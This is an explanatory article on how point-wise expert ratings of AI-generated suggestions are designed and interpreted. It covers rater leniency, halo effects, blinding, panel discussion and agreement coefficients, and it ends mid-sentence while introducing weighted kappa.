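# Point-wise expert rating of AI-generated suggestions: how protocols are designed and what they can and cannot show

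## What it means to rate one suggestion at a time

In point-wise expert rating, a person trained in the relevant field reads one AI-generated suggestion and scores it on a stated scale, with no other suggestion shown beside it. A suggestion here is any AI output that someone might use, such as clinical advice, an idea for an experiment, or a critique of a philosophical argument. Researchers use the method when there is no answer key and a lay reader could not reliably tell good advice from bad. They usually average the scores and draw conclusions about the AI system that wrote the suggestions. How far those conclusions hold depends on whether the raters agree with one another, whether a different panel of raters would have produced the same result, and whether a highly rated suggestion is in fact a good one. A study can do well on one of these and badly on another.

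The method comes from the psychology of the 1920s and 1930s. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone showed how to place things like handwriting specimens on a numerical scale using only judgements about which of two is better. In 1932 Rensis Likert published what is now called the Likert scale, in which respondents mark how strongly they approve of or agree with a statement and the researcher adds up the marks.

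### The parts of a rating

Every point-wise rating has five parts: a suggestion, a rater, a criterion (the one quality being judged), a scale and an instruction. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (Dinç, Akay and Ates, 2026) is a fairly typical example. Immune thrombocytopenia is a disorder that lowers a child's platelet count and can cause bleeding. The researchers asked three free chatbots 40 questions that a worried parent might have about it, and each of the 120 answers was one suggestion. The raters were a specialist in childhood blood disorders and cancer, a general paediatrician and a final-year trainee in the specialty. They scored every answer on seven criteria: medical accuracy, completeness, fit with guidelines, safety and emergency triage, comprehensibility, empathy, and low risk of harmful misinformation. The scale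 ran from 1 to 5 and had anchors, which are written descriptions of what a point on the scale means. The instruction was to judge the full answer as advice for a parent of a child with the disorder.

The intended reader is easy to overlook. An answer that is ideal for a parent may be too vague to help a haematologist, so a rater who pictures the wrong reader will give a different score even if they judge the medicine correctly.

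The same number can also mean different things in two studies. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of replies to people who had asked for help with self-discipline on Reddit. Raters marked their agreement with six statements about each reply, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For the clinicians in the thrombocytopenia study, 5 was the best possible score, but here it means mild agreement with a statement, such as that the reply is likely to be effective. On one of the six statements, that the reply seems more concerned with pleasing the person than with objective guidance, a high mark counts against the reply. The raters were teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors, who are experts in a looser sense than the clinicians. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they "may not technically be".

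### Comparisons, checklists and outcomes

In a pairwise judgement the rater sees two suggestions and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Some studies use larger sets. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a survey in which experts view three AI responses side by side and choose a favourite for content, for formatting and overall. Such questions capture only relative assessments, as the paper notes, so the favourite may still be poor. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a comparison can rank A above B but cannot record that both are bad, whereas a scale from 1 to 10 lets a rater put both near the bottom. Thurstone's original theory has the same limit, because a scale derived from comparisons has an arbitrary zero, which the researcher sets by picking one specimen as the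 origin.

Comparison, however, is less sensitive to a judge's mood. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood will see a little more merit than usual in both specimens of a pair, so it has little effect on the choice between them. The same mood directly raises a point-wise score.

Point-wise and comparative rating are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contrasts comparative judgement with scoring each criterion in a rubric, which is point-wise if the rater sees one output at a time. But *MENLO* (2025), which tests automated judges (language models that do the scoring), includes a condition in which the judge sees two responses together and grades each separately. Those grades look like point-wise scores, even though the judge could see the other response when giving them. A milder form of comparison occurs whenever raters score several suggestions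 for the same problem in turn. Kumar and colleagues had each person score four anonymous replies to a post, so by the fourth reply the rater had three others in mind. Thurstone thought that an unusually good specimen would lower the judge's opinion of the one next to it, though only slightly for complicated things like handwriting.

With a checklist, the rater records whether a suggestion meets a requirement. The rater does not have to decide how good the suggestion is, because whoever wrote the checklist has already decided what matters. Dinç and colleagues collected both scores and checklist judgements. Besides giving the seven scores, the clinicians flagged any answer with unsafe content or with hallucination, meaning fabricated or unsupported claims. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average total, 32.78 out of 35, but it also produced the only two flagged answers among the 120. One gave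 overgeneralised advice about autoimmune testing, and the other gave unsupported counselling about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Two flagged answers are too few to rank the three chatbots on safety, but they show that a chatbot with a high average score can still give an answer no clinician would want a parent to follow.

None of these methods measures what happens when someone uses the suggestion. In the thrombocytopenia study, no family received any of the answers. A rater who agrees that advice is likely to be effective is making an informed prediction, and testing that prediction would require following people who took the advice.

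### What goes into a score

Suppose a rater gives a suggestion a 4. Some of that 4 comes from the suggestion and some comes from the rater. The standard way to separate them treats a score as a sum of four parts:

$$X_{ij} = Q_i + L_j + P_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives to suggestion $i$, and the terms on the right are as follows.

- $Q_i$ is the quality of the suggestion on the criterion in question.
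- $L_j$ is the rater's leniency, a tendency to score everything higher or lower than other raters do.
- $P_{ij}$ is this rater's particular reaction to this suggestion. A paediatrician who once saw a bad reaction to a vaccine might mark down one piece of vaccination advice and otherwise score just like everyone else.
- $E_{ij}$ is momentary error, such as a lapse of attention or a passing mood, which would probably come out differently if the same rater scored the same suggestion next week.

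Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, gives nearly the same model but writes quality as an overall average plus each rated item's deviation from that average.

If each rater scores each suggestion only once, nobody can separate $P_{ij}$ from $E_{ij}$, because a settled objection and a careless slip look the same in the data. $Q_i$ is quality as raters of this sort would see it on average, so if they all share a mistaken belief, the mistake becomes part of $Q_i$ and their agreement won't reveal it. Hallgren makes the corresponding distinction between reliability and validity, noting that raters can give very similar scores on an instrument that fails to measure what it was meant to.

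Leniency is the best-known of the rater's contributions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists it among the classical effects in human essay marking, with a literature going back at least to 1980. Much of that literature uses the opposite term, severity. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), for example, a severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. That paper uses a many-facet Rasch model. Such models estimate each rater's severity separately from the quality of the things rated. They also don't assume, as the sum above does, that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

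How much raters differ in leniency varies from panel to panel, and sometimes they hardly differ. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) reports on a study in which three raters scored AI-written code and the analysis gave each rater a separate baseline. The variance between baselines was 0.0014, against 2.8027 for the error term. The paper interprets this as high consistency among the raters, which seems too strong. The small variance means that the raters' average scores were nearly the same, but raters with the same average can still disagree about most of the individual programs. That disagreement would be counted in the much larger error term.

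A made-up example shows what leniency does when it is the only thing separating the raters. Raters A, B and C each score the same four suggestions from 1 to 5:

| Suggestion | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater's mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

No two raters give any suggestion the same score, but they all rank suggestion 1 highest, suggestion 3 lowest, and suggestions 2 and 4 tied in between. Whether this counts as good or bad agreement depends on the coefficient used. In the model's terms, A has a leniency of +1, B of 0 and C of −1, and the other two rater terms are zero everywhere, so each score is exactly the suggestion's mean plus the rater's leniency. Leniency is relative, so the table shows that A scores two points higher than C, but not which of them is closer to the truth.

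Suppose system X wrote suggestion 2 and system Y wrote suggestion 4. Every rater considers the two equally good. But if only rater A scores X's suggestion and only rater C scores Y's, X gets a 4 and Y gets a 2, and the whole gap comes from the choice of raters. An unlucky assignment can also reverse the ranking. If X wrote suggestion 3 and Y wrote suggestion 2, the same raters give X a 3 and Y a 2, so the system with the worse suggestion scores higher.

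More data of the same kind will not fix this. With 400 suggestions from each system, the false gap would still be two points, but with a narrower confidence interval. Katoch and colleagues make the same complaint about leaderboards that rely on automated judges. Statistical correction needs some overlap between raters, and here there is none, so the scores would be exactly the same whether A is lenient or X is better.

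The remedy is to have the same people score both systems. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes having the same three annotators evaluate every system's translation of a given document. Each annotator's leniency then raises or lowers all the systems' scores alike, so subtracting one system's average from another's removes it. A crossed design, in which every rater scores every suggestion, guarantees this for the whole study but gives each rater more work.

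### Three conclusions people draw from ratings

Reports of expert ratings tend to conclude that a suggestion is good enough to use, that one system beats another, or that the AI matches experts. Each claim needs different evidence.

Calling a suggestion good enough requires a cut-off on the scale and a reason, independent of the ratings, for putting it there. Rater leniency matters most here, because it can't cancel out as it can when two systems are compared. With a cut-off of 4, rater A in the table would pass three of the four suggestions, B would pass one and C none. The table already uses a crossed design, so that doesn't solve the problem. Averaging the three raters' scores passes only suggestion 1, but a panel of three people like A would have passed three suggestions. It would help to have anchors concrete enough to bring A and C closer to the same reading of a 4, along with some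 evidence that suggestions scoring 4 turn out well in use. Dinç and colleagues used written anchors but had no such evidence, and they warn against treating their total score as a clinical safety threshold.

Showing that X beats Y does not require knowing what a 4 means in absolute terms, provided that the same raters score both systems on the same questions and there are enough questions to distinguish the difference from noise. But raters' individual preferences may not cancel out. A rater who likes reassuring prose will consistently favour whichever system writes it. Hiding the systems' names helps only partly. The clinicians in the thrombocytopenia study did not know which chatbot was which, but each chatbot kept the same code letter throughout, and a recognisable style could have given it away. Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.78, against 30.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29.98 for GPT-5.3-mini.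 Most of that lead came from completeness, comprehensibility and empathy, while scores for accuracy and safety were much the same for all three. The ratings therefore support a claim about communication, and only for one answer per question on one day in May 2026.

To show that AI matches experts, a study needs suggestions written by experts, mixed in with the AI's and scored under the same conditions by raters who do not know the source. It also needs a margin, set in advance, within which scores count as matching. Without one, "no significant difference" may only mean that the study had too few suggestions to detect a real difference. The thrombocytopenia study contained no answers written by humans, so it cannot test this claim, however high the scores. Kumar and colleagues did include human advice, using two comments for each of 50 posts, the top-voted one and one at the 90th percentile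 of votes. The AI replies ranked higher overall. But the human advice came from Reddit commenters, and the people with professional experience of giving advice only did the rating. The study therefore shows that the models outdid popular advice from a crowd, but not how they would compare with a good counsellor's reply to the same post.

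## Designing the protocol: criteria, scales, blinding and discussion

### One score or several

The first decision is whether raters give one overall score or score several criteria separately. A single score is quick, but it can hide differences in how raters weigh the same qualities. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and from physicians to 70 questions that medical staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. Their main measure was a 5-point score for "quality of information", which covered eight criteria, including completeness and the absence of irrelevant detail. A 3 could therefore mean that an answer was mediocre throughout, or that the rater found it complete but marked it down for irrelevant detail.

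Separate criteria show where a suggestion fails, provided raters can judge each criterion on its own. The main obstacle is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects the score on every criterion. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike in 1920 and notes that the effect occurs even when people have enough evidence to judge each quality independently. If a rater likes a suggestion's confident tone and therefore raises its scores for accuracy, safety and completeness, the three scores repeat the same piece of evidence.

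A high correlation between criteria can be a sign of a halo effect. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared teachers' and language models' scores for student essays. With GPT-3.5, an early model, the correlations between criteria were nearly always 0.8 or more, and the paper suggests that the model may have relied more on the scores it had already given than on the essay. The teachers' scores were less strongly correlated across criteria. But a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because a student who plots a story well may also write good sentences. Raters can also merge criteria without meaning to. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers reduced a long list of criteria to a few broad impressions and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references.

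The usual remedy for halo effects is to score one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this with automated judges, citing research on halo effects in people. It takes much more work with human experts. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists score 312 chatbot answers on six criteria. To score one criterion at a time, each orthodontist would have had to do 1,872 readings instead of 312.

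### Scale points and anchors

A scale with more points can record finer differences, but this is useful only if raters can perceive them. *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of AI on office tasks, has raters mark each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* uses four labelled points for accuracy, from inaccurate to completely accurate, and a yes or no for whether an answer contains fabricated information. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) lets raters choose any number from 0 to 1 when scoring critiques of philosophical positions.

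The experience of Cooper and colleagues suggests that fine distinctions are more useful near the ends of the scale than in the middle. When two of their raters gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 that differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes could not find a concrete reason for the difference. Reasons were easier to find near the ends. When one rater gave 0.01 and the other 0.1, discussion usually turned up a specific consideration or a different reading of the text. A 5-point scale would probably have lost little in the middle, but it would have merged 0.01 and 0.1.

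Anchors need to explain the differences between points on a scale as well as name them. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score grant applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), with one adjective for each number. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, point out that the agency deliberately leaves the difference between "exceptional" and "outstanding" to the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers then have to decide for themselves what the numbers mean, and different panels may reach different interpretations.

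In Ozcan and Allaf's study, one author and an outside orthodontist tried the draft rubric on ten answers and rewrote the anchors they had read differently. The three raters then judged whether each criterion was relevant. Only two thought patient-centredness was, but the researchers kept it and added behavioural markers, which are specific things to look for in the text. Phrases that invite the patient to share in the decision counted in an answer's favour, and phrases like "just trust your doctor" counted against it. For personalisation, the markers included a direct reference to a worry the patient had named, such as an upcoming wedding. Markers like these give raters less room to differ, but they also make it easier for a chatbot to score well by mentioning the wedding while giving advice that ignores it.

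### What raters may look up

A correctness score depends on what raters check the suggestion against. In the oncology study, three specialists judged every answer against the evidence available up to June 2024, so no system lost marks for missing a later trial. A fixed date makes the comparison fair, but a high score then means only that the advice was right as of that date.

In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) had two volunteers score 528 AI responses, each shown with the policy it was supposed to follow. The study did not require credentials in law or medicine, so "factuality" meant only that a response fitted the information supplied and made no obviously unsupported claims. Any careful rater can apply that rule consistently, but it will not catch false claims that sound plausible.

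When raters rely on their own knowledge, the number of errors they find depends on the rater. Krichevsky and colleagues' three raters, who had one, four and 23 years of professional experience, reported factual errors in 32, 23 and 39 of the same 70 ChatGPT answers respectively. The most experienced rater found the most, as one would expect, but the least experienced found more than the rater with four years. Some of the difference may come from what they counted as an error, since their comments show that they sometimes included omissions. A written rule on whether to count omissions would have been easy to add.

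### Hiding the source

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing who or what wrote a suggestion. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for judging studies of medical question-answering by AI, explains that blinding matters because raters' beliefs about AI, or about a particular model, can affect their scores without their noticing. The checklist also asks researchers to report whether the blinding worked, since style can still reveal the source.

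Blinding failed in Krichevsky and colleagues' study. They deleted revealing sentences, such as the chatbot's statements that it was an AI, and put the two answers to each question in random order. The three raters still identified the chatbot's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. Length alone may have been enough to identify it, since ChatGPT's median answer was 186 words and the physicians' was 77. The raters, who had co-written the study, preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. Those answers may well have been better, since one of ChatGPT's described tazobactam, a drug given together with an antibiotic, as a sedative. But the preference scores can't show how much of the gap came from the answers and how much from the raters' opinion of chatbots.

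One way to hide which answers came from AI is to edit the text. For *AI in the Hot Seat*, a cardiologist removed disclaimers and conversational filler from the AI answers to match the physicians' style, without changing the clinical content. The researchers then told 30 evaluators that they were comparing twelve trainees, although seven were language models. Blinding probably can't be made much stronger than this. However, it requires deceiving the raters, and they score an edited version that no user of the AI would have seen.

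Blinding is easier when every suggestion comes from an AI. After three orthodontists had finished scoring, Ozcan and Allaf showed each of them 30 answers and asked which of three models had written each one. The orthodontists were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and the researchers concluded that the blinding had worked. That seems broadly fair, although all three did better than chance, and 30 answers are too few to distinguish a slight ability to recognise a model from luck. Asking at the end was sensible, because a rater who has to guess after every answer will start looking for clues.

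Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still see features of its writing, such as length. In the same study, Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as long as those of the other two models, and across the study answer length correlated with total score at 0.75. Gemini scored highest before the researchers adjusted for length and slightly lower than the other two afterwards. Some of the extra words may have been useful, so the adjustment could be too harsh.

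There is less evidence on how much blinding changes scores. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to rate 75 AI answers knowing the source and 75 without knowing it. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both stages. But the stages used different clinical questions, and in the unblinded stage the physicians had questioned the models themselves, asking up to ten questions per case. Distrust of AI may have lowered their unblinded scores, and a liking for answers they had obtained themselves may have raised them, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

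### Order of presentation and training

*A Comparative Evaluation of Three Large Language Models for Parent‐Centered Questions*, a study of advice on anorexia, presented the advice in random order so that the psychiatrists rating it could not work out its source from a pattern. A random order also stops rater fatigue from affecting mainly one system's scores. If all the raters share one random order, however, they will all be tired when they reach the same suggestions, and averaging their scores won't remove the effect. Giving each rater a different order avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

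Shuffling all the suggestions together adds reading time, because the rater has to reread the same long question for each one. Cooper and colleagues usually avoid this by showing critiques of the same position in sequence, which makes the scores partly comparative.

Most careful protocols begin with a training round. *EvoCowork*'s raters all scored the same eight outputs, discussed the wording of the rubric, and then discarded those scores. Li and Shen did the same with 36 items. Discarding the scores makes sense because the raters have heard one another's views on those items, so their agreement on them would show little.

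Training does not always produce close agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in project management and conflict resolution. After several calibration rounds, Cohen's kappa was only 0.45 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The effects of training may also not last. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators' use of the criteria drifted from one round to the next.

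### Scoring first, discussing afterwards

Raters should submit their scores before seeing anyone else's, since otherwise researchers can't tell how far they would have agreed on their own. Researchers can then handle disagreements by averaging the scores, asking someone else to decide, or having the raters discuss them. In *EvoCowork*, a third rater settles any requirement on which the first two disagree. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), the two authors scored 4,134 pieces of AI advice themselves. When their scores differed by two or more points on any criterion, they discussed the difference and gave a joint score with written reasons. Li and Shen set similar triggers for joint review in advance, and 100 of their 528 items met them.

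Deciding in advance which disagreements trigger a review prevents researchers from reopening only the scores they dislike. But if both raters make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so nobody looks at the item again.

Discussion brings a panel's scores closer together, but it is harder to establish whether it makes them better. The most informative experiment comes from grant review. Pier and colleagues recruited 42 reviewers with NIH experience, divided them into four panels, and gave the panels overlapping sets from a pool of 25 cancer research applications. In each panel, three reviewers scored each application in advance, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

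| | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

So reviewers came to agree with the others on their panel, while the panels moved apart. For applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. The comparison covers only twelve applications and has a p-value of 0.051, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the rise from 0.09 to 0.67 probably doesn't mean that each of the four panels got closer to the truth, because the panels would then have moved closer to one another too.

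In one exchange, three reviewers each announced a 4 for the same application. The chair remarked that this was a very good score given the concerns they had just raised, and all three changed it to a 5. Another panel, whose average score for the application before discussion was also 3.0, still averaged 3.0 afterwards. The chair may have been right, but the three reviewers' unanimity is not evidence of that, because they agreed perfectly both before and after the remark.

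Other work on grant review is broadly consistent with this, though less dramatic. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable, although reviewers in its own sample of European grants agreed closely before and after meeting. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Panel members interviewed for *Applicants as reviewers* valued hearing new perspectives but said that one dominant person could sway a whole panel.

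Discussion can also lead raters to change an overall score without changing the criterion scores that are supposed to explain it. According to *NIH peer review*, only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion changed any criterion scores to match. If a protocol allows revision, raters should therefore give every score again, with a reason for each change.

### Repeated items

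Some studies show a rater the same suggestion twice, some weeks apart and without warning. This is the only direct way to separate a rater's stable opinion of a suggestion ($P_{ij}$ in the model of a score) from momentary error ($E_{ij}$). If a philosopher gives a critique 0.3 in both March and May while everyone else gives it 0.7, the philosopher has a stable opinion. If the philosopher's second score is 0.7, the first was probably a momentary error. However, experts have to spend time on suggestions they have already scored, and if the gap is too short, they may simply remember their first score.

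An easier check is to plant items with an obvious answer. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) hid 13 of them among 113 pairs of questions, and both human raters got all 13 right. They also chose the first of the two options about half the time, so neither favoured a position. These checks show that the raters were paying attention, but not that either would judge a difficult item the same way twice.

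### A worked protocol: critiques of philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues' dataset illustrates most of these choices. They wanted expert scores for reasoning about questions that have no answer key and no accepted method of settling them, such as whether utilitarianism is true, partly to test how well language models judge arguments. They reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on whether a given objection damages an argument for it, so raters read a position and then a critique of it, and score the critique. The dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques.

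Each critique gets a score from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the proportion of the text that adds nothing to the criticism, so a low score is better.
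- Single issue is whether the critique keeps to one objection.
- Overall is how good the critique is, all things considered.

One of the positions is an argument meant to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought" by deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

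One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks all morality is nonsense could accept it. Another objects to the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen scored both critiques, and the table gives their scores in that order.

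| Criterion | Attack on first premise | Attack on second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

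There is little sign of a halo here. The first critique fails completely, yet all three raters gave it full marks for centrality and clarity. Its correctness score is less clear-cut, because two raters gave it 0, the score for a critique in which every statement is wrong, even though it correctly states that the argument is logically valid. The rubric's instruction to weight errors by their importance to the critique may explain those zeros, but a mild halo would produce the same scores.

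#### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

The anchors for strength and centrality are proportions. A centrality of $c$ means that refuting the attacked claims would cut a reader's confidence in the position by a fraction $c$. A strength of $s$ means that the critique cuts confidence in the attacked claims by a fraction $s$. The product $c \times s$ is then the fraction by which the critique cuts confidence in the position.

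To put numbers on an example from the rubric, suppose a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either one would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the attack has a strength of 0.6, the chance of X falls from 50% to 20% and the chance of Z falls from 75% to 60%. This is a loss of one fifth, which equals the centrality times the strength ($1/3 \times 0.6$).

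In practice raters often cannot tell which claim a critique is attacking. Suppose a critique says that approval voting is bad because it fails a very important test, but the test is unimportant. One rater may take the target to be approval voting as a whole, and score the critique as central but weak. Another may take the target to be the narrow claim that approval voting passes the test, and score the critique as strong but peripheral. Both agree on how much damage the critique does, but they divide it differently between centrality and strength. Cooper and colleagues therefore use the product of the two scores, and don't try to resolve disagreements about either one alone. They keep the separate scores because raters found them helpful to think with.

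One critique in the dataset, of approval voting, shows how far this helps. Emery Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94, but their products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32. The other two raters' products were 0.28 and 0.21, so some of the disagreement was about the critique itself.

#### One main rater

Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and five other people gave between 25 and 211 each. The split is probably this uneven because rating is slow. A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so 946 ratings would have taken about 80 to 240 hours even if every pair had been short. Raters are supposed to verify logical and mathematical claims where practical, and empirical claims where it is easy. Otherwise, they enter how likely they think the claim is to be true.

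Having one main rater keeps leniency constant, but her particular reactions are then part of nearly every score, and for most critiques there is nobody else to average them with. The other raters mainly serve as a check. To measure how far two people's ratings of a critique differ, the researchers use a weighted sum of the absolute differences $d$ between their scores:

$$0.5\,d_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{product}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,d_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,d_{\text{single issue}}$$

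If a critique's clarity score is below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, each weighted one half. On this measure, Oesterheld differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139 over 209 critiques, Nguyen by 0.151 over 103, and Alexander Kastner by 0.159 over 127. These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the measure doesn't correct for chance agreement. The average overall score is a little above 0.3, so two raters could look fairly close by giving low marks to the many weak critiques.

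#### Did the blinding hold?

The rating screen hides the source of a critique, although some early ratings predate that rule. Raters will still recognise any critique they wrote themselves, and Cooper and colleagues say that it is often obvious when a language model wrote one. In this dataset, style also hints at the score, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are nearly always strong. A rater who recognises the style therefore has reason to expect a certain score before considering the argument.

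A rater's guess about who wrote a critique matters most when the critique is vague. Models sometimes make a correct point and then add an example showing that they have not understood it, and the raters disagreed about how much credit such a point deserves. A rater who believes a philosopher wrote it will probably read the better argument into it, while one who suspects a chatbot may put it down to luck. The rubric limits the problem somewhat, since it gives no credit for appeals to authority and little or none for generic complaints, whoever makes them. But if someone used these scores to show that people write better critiques than models, part of the gap could come from the raters' expectations. Having an editor put a sample of the critiques into the same style and then rating them again would show how large that part is.

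#### What discussion changed

When two raters give a critique very different scores, they discuss it. A rater who has overlooked something, such as a plausible reading of the position, may add a new rating with the reason for the change, and the original rating stays in the dataset. Emery Cooper also rechecked her scores that differed most from those of the best automated judges.

To see what this achieves, the researchers set aside 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43, and a sixth rated 23. They scored independently, then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings that took seven or eight hours in total. They were told to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

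Before discussion, the raters' average distances from the mean of the group's final scores ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. After discussion, they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. Part of that decrease is automatic, because the mean includes each rater's own final score. With four raters, a final score's distance from the mean is only three quarters of its distance from the average of the other three.

Emery Cooper double-checked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this alone brought her from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to where the group ended up. She also had the automated judges' ratings but felt they helped little compared with checking again. The comparison is not clean, because her checked scores presumably influenced the final mean, but it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of discussion comes from rechecking, which raters can do independently.

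Discussion cleared up real oversights. Many large gaps in correctness came from raters misjudging by eye what proportion of a critique was true, and these were usually easy to settle. In the great majority of cases that had begun far apart, no two raters ended more than 0.3 apart. Three disagreements remained large. One concerned the position that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and calls it odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. The four raters' overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and their willingness to leave the gap open suggests that they were not simply giving way to one another.

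The raters were still a single panel, however, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Pier and colleagues' reviewers also converged within each of four panels, but the panels converged on different scores, which one panel alone could not have shown.

There is also a statistical cost. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If each of $k$ raters has the same error variance and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is only as precise as one from

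$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. Suppose that discussion leaves four raters with a correlation of 0.5 between their remaining errors. Their average is then worth that of 1.6 independent raters, although each of them may now be making smaller errors than before. For this reason it is valuable to keep the original ratings. The revised scores are probably the better estimate of how good a critique is, but only the originals can show how far the raters agreed.

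## Agreement and reliability are different quantities

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as the degree to which scores are identical, and reliability as how well a measurement distinguishes between the things it measures. It notes that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. The three raters in the made-up table near the start have no exact agreement but distinguish between the suggestions perfectly, so whether they did well depends on what their scores are for.

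### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of suggestions on which two raters give the same verdict. With a larger panel, researchers usually average it over all pairs of raters. Percent agreement can be high by chance alone. Two raters who each accept 90% of suggestions at random, without reading any, will agree on about 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

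$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen assumed that by chance each rater would hand out verdicts independently of the other, while still accepting the same share of suggestions as before. If the raters accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa is therefore the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. In an example from the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, two raters sort 100 subjects into two categories and agree on 75. One puts 55 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40 there, so chance agreement is $0.55 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.60 = 0.49$. Kappa is $(0.75 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49)$, or about 0.51.

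On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

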